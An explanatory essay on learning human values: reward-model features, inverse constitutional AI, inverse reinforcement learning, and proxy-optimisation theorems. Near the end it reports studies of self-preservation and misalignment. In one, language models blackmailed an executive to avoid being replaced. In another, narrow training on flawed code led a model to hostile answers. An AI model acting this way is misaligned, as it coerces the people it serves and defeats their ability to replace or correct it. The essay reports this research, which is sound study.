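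Movva and colleagues measured how well these features predicted people's choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features scored 0.672 on average and a full reward model scored 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of the full model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, 60 percent of people's written explanations for their choices matched at least one of the four features active in the pair they were judging, while 33 percent matched at least one of four random inactive features. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

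But Movva and colleagues chose the list's length of 32. They found that longer lists had more redundant features and hardly predicted choices better. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses the same kind of network, with feature numbers as high as 57,250. Feature 57,250 covers mathematical reasoning. Such a feature would have been of little use in Movva and colleagues' data, because they had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

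Different datasets also gave different features and sometimes opposite preferences. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, but less likely to win in a dataset that Anthropic collected to make its models helpful and harmless. LMArena visitors disliked refusals, even of toxic requests. Training one reward model on all these choices would average the preferences of people who wanted different things, or who wanted different things in different situations, such as when browsing a joke site or asking a medical question.

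In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability made an answer 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Most of the people choosing described themselves as on the left or in the centre, and Movva and colleagues think the answers were chosen less often because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. It would be a serious mistake for a learner to infer that these people didn't care about the environment.

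Even on a minor matter like formatting, a single weight for a feature can be accurate on average but wrong about many individuals. In the same dataset, people generally preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compressed choices into a short list of written principles, or "constitution". A language model proposes reasons for individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar reasons, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best. Formally, it looks for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

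agreement(p₀, p_M(c)),

where p₀ is the set of original choices and p_M(c) is the set that a language model M makes when it follows c.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, which has 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the majority choices without any principles, so the list could hardly improve its agreement. They therefore reversed every choice. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with only 27 percent of the reversed choices, which implies about 73 percent agreement with the originals. Given principles derived from 65 reversed choices, it agreed with 66 percent of the choices in a new set. With principles derived from 324 choices, it agreed with 61 percent, compared with 34 percent without principles. By AlpacaEval's own figures, one person agreed with the majority of the other three about 66 percent of the time.

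A list of principles that works for one model may not work for another. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the principles that helped GPT-4o.

The method also produced lists of three principles for each of two LMArena visitors, using only 9 choices from one and 12 from the other. Each list helped to reproduce the choices of the visitor it came from but did not transfer well to the other. Findeis and colleagues chose two people with different tastes and tested each list on the choices used to write it, so the result shows that the method can describe individual differences but not that three principles could predict a person's future choices. They also warn that different lists may explain the same choices equally well, and that a principle that reproduces people's choices need not be the reason they made them.

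### One principle instead of many

Anthropic had already tried an even shorter list. In *constitutional AI*, a language model judges answers against written principles, and developers use its judgements to train another model. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced the usual list with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models they trained became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like gaining power. But more detailed lists gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

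*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model trained on a general principle was better at detecting harmful answers than one trained on human choices. It also notes that the model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its training data, and may adopt whichever views are most common there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that values are simple, because the principle is enough only for a model that has already learned a great deal about people. The smaller models in 2023 apparently hadn't learned enough, since Kundu and colleagues report the successful result for their largest ones.

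Longer lists don't necessarily contain more information. Two later tests of rules for robots, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), used both the single principle and a nine-rule version as baselines. The nine rules include not being a threat to humanity, not posing a long-term risk to humanity and avoiding any harm to humanity. Anyone who understood one of these could guess most of the others.

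Researchers can use statistics to remove such repetition. *C3AI* (2025) used a method related to factor analysis to reduce 185 principles to 14, and a set of 58 principles from Anthropic to 15. Even so, the list of 14 includes "Humanity First", "Human Welfare" and "Humanity Alignment". It also includes "Autonomy Values", which may be harder to apply than any of those three. Two people could agree that a doctor should respect a patient's autonomy but disagree about whether she should let him refuse a blood transfusion.

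### Values that everyone shares

All these methods describe differences, either between people or between the answers they compare. Suppose the questionnaire about power and care had a fifth statement, "I don't want to be in severe pain", and all 500 people gave it the highest rating. Its variance would be 0, so it would not affect any component. But a machine meant to act on people's values would need this information more urgently than anything else on the form.

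The same thing happens to a lesser extent with values that people rate differently. In 2001 Schwartz and Bardi found that average priorities were similar in most of the countries they studied. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were usually near the top, while power, tradition and stimulation were near the bottom. Correlations leave out these averages. If a factor analysis shows that Mara scores above average on benevolence, we learn how she compares with other people, but not how much she or anyone else would give up to help a friend.

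Comparisons between chatbot answers have a similar gap. As Movva and colleagues point out, if both answers to every question reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the choices can't show which kind people prefer. What developers can learn therefore depends on how they produce the answers. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, which differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss a subject. For Community Alignment, developers asked one model for four answers that reflected diverse values, and these differed more in content. Neither dataset is likely to include an answer that ends with a threat to the reader's children, so neither could show how strongly people would object to one.

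A short profile can also miss differences that matter a lot to people. None of Schwartz's 40 questions is about hospitals, so Mara and her twin Tess could give identical answers even though Mara is far more afraid of hospitals than Tess is.

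## What a learner can infer from behaviour under each theory

A learner that watched the twins for a year would probably notice a difference that the questionnaire misses, because Tess would visit the hospital more often than Mara. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from such choices, looking for a reward function that explains them. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, starting with a reward function and looking for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

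To do this, it needs a record of what Mara chose in each situation and a set of candidate reward functions. It also needs an assumption about how she plans, meaning how she gets from what she wants to what she does. It then calculates how likely her choices would be under each candidate and favours the one that makes them most likely.

The usual assumption about planning is that people are *noisily rational*, so they choose better options more often but not every time. If Q(a) is the total reward that Mara would expect from option a under candidate R, she chooses a with probability

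P(a | R) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)),

where the sum runs over all her options b. With two options, this is the formula that developers use to train reward models. The learner then applies Bayes's rule,

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R),

where P(R) is how likely it thought R was before it saw any choices.

Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that Mara cares about food or that she cares about company, and thinks them equally likely. If she cares about food, dinner is worth 2 to her and the visit 0. If she cares about company, the values are reversed. She would choose the visit 88 percent of the time if she cared about company and 12 percent of the time if she cared about food. After she goes to the hospital once, the learner is 88 percent confident that she cares about company, and after a second visit, 98 percent.

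### How much data each theory needs

This was quick because there were only two candidates, but a theory with more parts allows many more. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) work out how the amount of data a learner needs grows with the number of parts when it learns by watching an expert, such as a good driver. They assume the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known measurable properties, or *features*, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. They can drive, but they doubt they could write down the right weights.

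A theory with a single desire doesn't remove this difficulty. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a driver may really be maximising her personal happiness, which is easy to state in English. But someone would still have to tell a machine how her happiness depends on lanes, speeds and collisions.

Their learner adds up how much of each feature the expert gets over time, with later amounts counting for less:

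μ = E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)],

where φ(sₜ) is the list of feature values at time t. If w is the list of weights, the expert's total expected reward is w·μ. The learner starts with an arbitrary way of driving. It finds the weights on which the expert beats everything it has tried so far by the widest margin, then works out the best way of driving for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats this until the margin is tiny. Some mixture of its attempts then has almost the same feature totals as the expert, so it does almost as well whatever the true weights are.

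To come within ε of the expert's total reward with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see m demonstrations, where

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ).

So the number grows roughly as k log k. The proof assumes that every feature lies between 0 and 1, that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, and that the learner knows how the environment works. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that the proof also assumes the learner measures the features on the right scale.

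The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be far more than the learner needs. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound for a similar method that grows only as log k, and they believe it holds for Abbeel and Ng's method too. Because the weights sum to at most 1, the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. The learner therefore only has to get each feature's total about right, and extra features make this slightly harder.

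Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied learners that see people choose between two options. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that people choose by the noisily rational formula. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the weights is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than

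C√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

or roughly the square root of d/n. C is a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. In the worst case, no method can do much better. To keep the error the same, the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of features.

The table shows these results applied to the three invented descriptions of Mara: seven drives, a linear map with 2,100 weights, and a full matrix with 70,000 entries. For demonstrations, the learner must have a 95 percent probability of coming within a tenth of the highest possible total reward. The figures for comparisons are based on the assumption that 1,000 comparisons are enough for seven weights.

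| Numbers to learn | Demonstrations, k log k bound | Demonstrations, log k bound | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7,900 | 10,100 | 1,000 |
| 2,100 | 4.8 million | 20,400 | 300,000 |
| 70,000 | 208 million | 26,700 | 10 million |

If Mara made one comparison every ten seconds for eight hours a day, she would finish the first row in under three hours and the second in about 15 weeks. The last row would take more than nine years, and many of the entries would have changed by then.

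The log k column grows so slowly because the learner only has to copy the expert. It can match her feature totals without knowing which features she cares about, and Abbeel and Ng say their method may never recover her true reward function. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the 2019 overview, calls this kind of goal *narrow value learning*, which aims at good behaviour in a limited domain. In *ambitious value learning*, the learner has to work out people's underlying values and use them to judge new situations, so it needs to know how much weight people give each feature.

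Description length sets a minimum on the number of choices a learner must observe. A choice between two options gives the learner at most one bit of information. If each number takes ten bits, or about three decimal digits, and the learner can't predict any of them in advance, it needs at least 70 choices for the drives, 21,000 for the linear map and 700,000 for the matrix. A learner that already knows what most people like needs fewer, because it only has to find out where Mara differs from them.

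### Choices that never come up

These figures also assume that the observed choices let the learner tell the features apart. Suppose the learner describes the hospital visit with two features, "company" and "this particular friend". Mara gets both when she visits and neither when she stays at home. If the visit is worth 8, her choices fit just as well whether the company is worth 8 and the friend nothing, or the other way round. More evenings like these wouldn't help. The learner would have to see her choose between her friend and an actor who was equally good company.

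Zhu and colleagues' bound allows for this by measuring error only along the directions in which the compared options differed. In their example, one option scores (1, 1) on two features and the other scores (1, 0). The learner can't infer the first feature's weight from any number of choices between them, because both options score 1 on that feature.

This matters once the learner acts. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which a learner that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. An option that hardly ever appears in the data can look best by luck. They propose a pessimistic learner, which judges each plan by the lowest value consistent with the data. Such a learner would be slow to take harmful actions that are rare in the data, such as putting a wire in someone's brain, but it would also be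 slow to suggest harmless ones, such as a new kind of holiday.

A learner can do better if it chooses what to ask. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs that differ in ways that earlier comparisons covered poorly. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that asks for expert demonstrations in the situations where it expects to learn the most. The expected number of demonstrations is then at most the learner's initial uncertainty divided by the least it expects to learn from each demonstration.

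A few months of ordinary life would probably include most of the trade-offs that matter among seven drives, such as missing a meal to see someone. But most rows of a matrix with 70,000 entries would never affect any choice the learner saw. Nobody can stage a catastrophe to see whether Mara would avoid it, so the learner has to derive her view of such events from her other values, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, or ask her.

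### When the learner does not know how people plan

Even the choices that do come up can mislead. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

Noisy rationality allows for occasional mistakes, but not for one that keeps happening. Suppose Mara eats at home ten evenings in a row because she wrongly believes that visiting hours end before she finishes work. A learner that compares the two candidates above and has no information about her belief will put the odds at almost 500 million to one that she cares about food and not company. More evenings like these will raise those odds further.

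The learner could try to infer both how she plans and what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both. They call what a person would do in every possible situation her *policy*, π. A *planner*, p, is a rule that turns a reward function, R, into a policy, and it contains all of her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π. They suppose that the learner already knows π perfectly, so there is no more behaviour for it to observe.

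For any reward function R, some planner p makes the pair fit the observed policy π, because p can be the rule that produces π regardless of R.

Two of Mara's choices are to cook dinner when she is hungry and to visit her friend when she has eaten. The four pairs below fit both choices, and the first uses the rewards from the drive theory.

| What she wants | How she plans | What a machine serving those wants would do |
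|---|---|---|
| Hungry: dinner 9.4, visit 2.4. After eating: dinner −9.4, visit 9.0 | Picks the higher reward | Help her to eat, then help her to visit |
| The same numbers with every sign reversed | Picks the lower reward | Send her to the hospital hungry, and feed her again when she is full |
| Nothing, since every reward is 0 | Cooks when hungry and visits after eating, whatever the rewards | Anything at all |
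| 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else | Picks the higher reward | Keep her doing exactly what she does now, mistakes included |

One could extend all four to cover everything else she would ever do. Choosing the wrong one may lead to a very large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

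It seems natural to prefer the simplest pair, but this doesn't help. Given any pair that fits, a very short program can produce π by applying p to R. Given π, another short program can produce the pair with no rewards, by attaching a reward of 0 to a planner that always outputs π. So

K(pair with no rewards) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c,

where c is a small constant. No pair can be much simpler than this one, and the same is true of the pair that rewards whatever she does. The pair with reversed signs is about as simple as the sensible pair, since one only has to add two minus signs.

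The size of c depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to languages in which steps like adding a minus sign are short. They also show that counting the program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. The learner can't avoid the problem by looking only for the simplest reward function or only for the simplest planner, because a reward of 0 is as simple as a reward function can be, and "pick the higher reward" is a very simple planner.

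They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the others. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People in different cultures disagree about which decisions are irrational, and one person's judgement can change from day to day. If the conjecture is true, K(values | behaviour) is large. Kosoy's conjecture suggests that it is small, because a short theory of imperfect rationality would make it easy to get from behaviour to the sensible pair. The theorem is compatible with both conjectures, since even if a short theory exists, someone would have to tell the learner to use it.

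The problem arises even under the simplest theory of values. If hedonism is true, the learner can rule out a reward for doing whatever Mara does. But it needs one more bit of information to tell whether she is good at seeking pleasure or bad at avoiding it. With seven drives, it may need seven such bits. Syed and Schapire assume the learner has this information, and their method can then do better than the expert it watches. With the full matrix, the learner might need to be told the sign of every entry.

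The ambiguity is most dangerous if the machine can change people. Mara's policy includes what she would do after a manipulative advertisement or brain surgery. One pair implies that she then wants whatever she has started to buy, while another implies that she wants the same things as before and the machine has overridden her planning.

Evidence from inside the brain could help a learner infer what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If the learner could see that her brain was using the cards and ignoring his manner, it would be much more likely that she wanted the money. But the learner would first have to know which brain activity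 represented the cards.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

Can Eren Sezener, another researcher in the 2019 overview, proposed this kind of search for the simplest pair. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, he thinks of human values as a reward function that can be arbitrarily complex. His learner looks for two programs, one for the reward function and one for the agent, that together reproduce the person's actions. It uses *Solomonoff induction*, which weights an explanation of L bits by 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter explanations count for more.

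Existing methods assume, for example, that people's rewards never change and that people plan almost perfectly. Sezener thought these assumptions were reasonable for teaching a robot to grasp things but unrealistic for human values, so he assumed simplicity instead. The theorem shows that this is not enough. The search could easily return a long program that imitates Mara and a very short one that gives everything a reward of 0.

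He might answer that even small differences in length matter, because each extra bit halves an explanation's weight. If the pair with reversed signs were ten bits longer than the sensible pair, it would be about a thousand times less likely. This is a fair point about the signs, although which pair is longer depends on the programming language. It doesn't help against the pair with no rewards, because if the sensible pair has to include thousands of facts about Mara's biases, it will be longer than that pair by far more than ten bits.

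Turchin and Denkenberger also object that no computer could carry out the search, and that the method treats everything a person does, even unconsciously, as evidence of her values.

### Assumptions that can help

People work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. A value learner needs such assumptions too.

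A pair and its reverse predict exactly the same behaviour, so by Bayes's rule, observing behaviour never changes the odds between them. The learner therefore can't correct a poor starting assumption by collecting more data, as it could in most statistical problems. Suppose it starts out 999 to 1 confident that Mara wants food when she is hungry, rather than wanting to avoid it and planning badly. After watching her for thirty years, it will still be 999 to 1 confident.

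Sarma and Hay's list of mammalian drives could provide the starting assumptions, or *prior*. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research in which a system learns how people plan partly from tasks where it already knows the rewards, and drives could be used similarly. A learner confident that hungry people want food can watch how they try to get it, including their mistakes. It can then use what it learns about their planning to infer what they want in other areas.

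This works only if people plan in much the same way about both. Mara may be sensible about dinner but keep putting off the hospital because she is afraid. The prior also helps more if she has only seven drives, because it then covers nearly everything she wants. If her values are a matrix, it covers the columns but very few of the rows.

Armstrong has suggested using regret. If Mara stays at home and later wishes she had gone to the hospital, the learner can take this as evidence that she valued the visit more. That counts against the pair with reversed signs, under which she should be glad she missed it. Turchin and Denkenberger object that a disorder could make someone regret all her choices, and her regrets would then be uninformative. Luck also affects ordinary regret, since Mara might wish she had stayed at home if she went and caught a cold on the ward.

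Muehlhauser has proposed another assumption, that only the values in the brain's goal-directed system count, not its habits and reflexes. On this view, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that once made it ill doesn't really want the food. This seems right, but it is a decision about which part of the brain matters, and observing more behaviour could not confirm it.

The learner can also ask people. Mara can say what she thinks of the wire even though nobody has offered her one. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots would use what people say as a sign of what they approve of, and what they choose as a sign of what they want. Bill Hibbard proposed building a model of each person and asking it to rate outcomes from 0 to 1. Sezener objected that such a model's answers could differ from its values.

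What people say about their values can also be unreliable. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the preferences people declare are often just social signalling. Muehlhauser and Helm cite an experiment in which people explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. So statements are probably best used as one source of evidence among several, though asking people is a very good way to find out whether they like pain.

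### What language models change

People's writing is full of judgements that a learner can't get from watching people act. A novelist might write that a man wanted tuna and picked up the anchovies by mistake. A language model that learns to predict such sentences also learns how people usually distinguish what someone wants from what he does. This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is behaviour too, and a system can predict it without pursuing anything it describes. But a developer can now use the phrase "what Mara wants", and the model already has the concepts to interpret it. K(values | language model) may therefore be very small.

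Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4's answers to moral questions weaken the case that alignment is hard partly because human values are complex. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had often made that case. Barnett asks whether people can obtain a function that gives the value of any outcome, and doesn't claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected AI to be unable to understand human values. An AI that understood values might still lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding alone wouldn't give people the function. But GPT-4 answered moral questions openly, and Barnett thought it did so nearly as well as an average person. If he is right, developers already have a rough version of the function and could in principle give it to another system to maximise.

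The usual reply is that the argument was always about what a system pursues. A very capable machine might know exactly what people value and make paperclips anyway, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Good answers to moral questions are therefore much weaker evidence of what a system will do than of what it knows. Critics add that a function that roughly captures human values may be good enough for giving advice but not for a powerful maximiser, which would seek out the outcomes that the function overrates.

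Barnett can accept much of this, since he claims only that specifying what a machine should care about has become easier. His argument is also weaker against the complexity thesis as Arbital states it, because Yudkowsky exempted indirect descriptions. An instruction to do what people value is one of these, since it refers a language model to what it has learned from their writing.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both sides. Yehudai and colleagues' short prompts and the five examples that Luo and colleagues needed for each new quality suggest that the remaining description is short.

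It may be just as short for bad values, though. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics, but the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in the same year that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse this kind of change.

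So a little extra training can select the good behaviour, as we would expect from Barnett's argument, and a little more can select its opposite. Similarly, the pair with reversed signs was as easy to describe as the sensible one. If K(values | language model) is small, developers can target the right values with little effort, but they can also instil the wrong ones by accident.

Another experiment from 2025 supports the distinction between knowing and pursuing, because it shows that a system can make the right moral judgement and act against it. Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 language models control of the email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then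 did it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the 96 percent figure doesn't predict how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

Barnett's comparison with an average person also leaves out the differences between individuals, and Movva and colleagues found that people differ even over bullet points. A language model may know everything people have written about hospitals without knowing about Mara's bad winter. She could tell it in one sentence. A learner that could only watch her might need months to notice that she avoids the hospital, and it could still conclude that she doesn't care much about her friend.

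## What happens when the learner's model has too few or too many parts

A learner could leave Mara's concern for her friend out of its model of her, or add a dislike of Tuesdays that she doesn't have, inferred from two bad ones. How much harm either error does depends on how her values combine and on how strongly the learner optimizes for its estimate of what she wants.

### Fragility

Yudkowsky's complexity thesis includes the claim that omitting a small part of human values can lose all of the value. Suppose 1,000 bytes specify exactly what makes happiness worthwhile. According to Arbital, an AI with only 950 of them may achieve 0 percent of the possible value rather than 95 percent. In its example, the AI understands everything about a good life except that somebody conscious has to live it. The *complexity of value* page compares this to dialling a friend's phone number with one of the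 ten digits wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend.

Yudkowsky gave other examples in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. A mind with almost all human values but not boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of helping a friend or making a discovery, but not doing these things, and become an experience machine that gives itself those feelings. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would be.

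The number of missing bytes is a poor measure of the damage. If the last 50 bytes gave the ideal room temperature to a hundred decimal places, losing them would do almost no harm. Phone numbers are an extreme case because one wrong digit can connect you to an unrelated person, whereas a reader can usually understand a sentence with one wrong letter. Even if values are incompressible, some bytes may matter little.

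A more specific worry, raised on Arbital, is that the examples people label for an AI may never involve some of the distinctions that matter. For instance, every good life anyone has described belonged to someone conscious, so a learner can't tell from these descriptions whether a good life requires consciousness.

### The theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an omission is certain to be harmful. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.

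The person gives a machine a *proxy*, a stand-in for her utility that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy rises when any of those J attributes rises. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can be.

The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

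In an invented example, a machine plans Mara's 40 free hours each week. She cares about meals, friends, exercise and music, and x hours of any one of them are worth √x to her, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The machine's designers thought only of meals and friends, so its proxy for her values counts only those two.

| Stage | Meals | Friends | Exercise | Music | Proxy | Value to Mara |
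|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Early | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| Later | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| End | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

At first the machine helps, because Mara was spending too little time on meals and friends. Then it starts to harm her, though the proxy keeps rising. It takes hours away from music because music adds nothing to the score, and spending those hours on other things raises it.

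Mara's loss is limited here because having no music at all is worth 0 to her, not some huge negative number. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to or below any given level u, however low, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is *compact*, which here means that it doesn't stretch off to infinity in any direction. In other words, changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad.

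Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much utility the person gains per unit of resource spent on it. If utility and cost are both sums over the separate attributes, the condition holds when each sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and no attribute ever becomes almost free.

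A website that recommends content illustrates the result. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy included, optimising it eventually left the designers worse off than when they began.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for the same resource. If Mara exercises by walking with her friends, a machine that gives her more time with friends also gives her more exercise, even if nobody has told it that exercise matters. Many things people value occur together like this. But a powerful machine may find a way to separate them, just as the drug separated pleasure from dinner and company.

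### The remedies they prove

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. The machine then can't harm them, and every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the machine may not be able to do much good either. In Mara's week, it would have to leave exercise and music at 16 hours each. She already divides the other 8 hours evenly, so it could not improve anything. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the machine has to avoid changing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

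Another remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy. At the start, an extra hour is worth about 0.25 to Mara if she spends it on meals or friends and about 0.125 if she spends it on exercise or music, so the proxy covers the right two attributes at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes brings real improvement as long as the world stays close enough to where it started. Before the world moves too far, the person has to choose a new proxy or switch the machine off. Mara should switch the machine off when she has 10 hours of each activity, which gives her the highest value she can reach, about 12.65.

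This works only if the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to improve the others. A wasteful machine might burn Mara's guitar to heat her dinner slightly faster. If there were no limit to how wasteful it could be, the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, Mara tells the machine to trade off her most sensitive attribute against her least sensitive one and leave everything else alone. In the example, the machine first evens out friends and music at 10 hours each, then does the same with meals and exercise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best possible state if the utility and constraint functions are suitably smooth and curved. But Mara has to know how much she would value a little more of each thing, and the machine must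 not interfere when she changes its instructions.

### How much variety a utility function needs

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety says that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must deal with. Aliman and Kester apply this law to a utility function meant to respect people's moral intuitions. If people's judgements depend on something the function leaves out, an attacker can construct a case that the function gets wrong.

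For example, suppose that one patient dies because a surgeon tried to save him and failed, and another dies because a nurse poisoned him. A function U(s′) that looks only at the resulting state s′ gives both cases the same number if the results are the same. Aliman and Kester therefore propose a function of the form

Uₓ(s, a, s′),

where s is the state before the action, a is the action, and x is the person judging. They think the judgement also depends on that person's bodily feelings, surroundings and past experience. Because these change, they suggest updating the function regularly, much as a democracy holds regular elections.

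These errors matter even without an attacker, because a machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find them by itself. But the argument is about how many distinctions a function must make, and a function that makes many can still have a short description. The rule "count the grains of sand" can tell a billion beaches apart. People also may not want the function to reflect everything that affects their judgements. If Mara judges more harshly when she is hungry, she might prefer a machine that ignores her hunger when deciding whom to blame.

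### Adding and multiplying

Under the theorem, an omitted attribute will fall, but the size of the loss depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose a good life has ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Ten factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Losing one of ten factors completely removes a tenth of the value if value is their average, but all of it if value is their product. With a product, even a small shortfall in every factor removes most of the value. A product is plausible for Yudkowsky's example of a good life that nobody consciously lives, since friendship and knowledge might be worth nothing to a being that feels nothing. Music seems different, because Mara's life would be worse without it but not worthless.

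The theories of value differ on how much harm it does to leave a part out. The association matrix, as written earlier, adds, so leaving out one row loses only what that row would have contributed. In the drive formula, a large shortage in one variable raises the drive more than the same total shortage spread across several. With exponents of 4 and 2, seven variables that are each 1 unit short give a drive of √7, or about 2.6, while a single variable that is 7 units short gives a drive of 49. A machine that left out one of Mara's drives could therefore do far more harm than one that served all seven slightly badly.

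*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, applies the multiplicative model to humanity's future. In a toy version, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the value of the future averages about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. Only about 1.5 percent of futures would reach 0.24, half the 99.9th-percentile score.

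Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model by describing a future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with little suffering and no war. They argue that this future could still fall far short of what was possible, for instance because people own conscious digital beings and treat them badly, or because nobody has any real friends. They compare it to the life of someone who has chronic pain but is otherwise doing well in every way, and who may be much worse off because of the pain.

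The toy model probably exaggerates the danger, because real factors are unlikely to be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well may also be wise enough to get several other things right. The scores also depend on the choice of scale. Taking the tenth root of the product would raise the score for ten factors at 0.9 from 0.35 to 0.9 without changing how outcomes rank. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to set the scale. A future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best one and extinction. On this scale, someone who values the future with ten factors at 0.9 at only 0.35 should trade it for a 40 percent chance of the best future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. Few people would accept, which suggests that most don't value small shortfalls in this way. The argument about losing a factor completely doesn't depend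 on which root is used, because any root of zero is zero.

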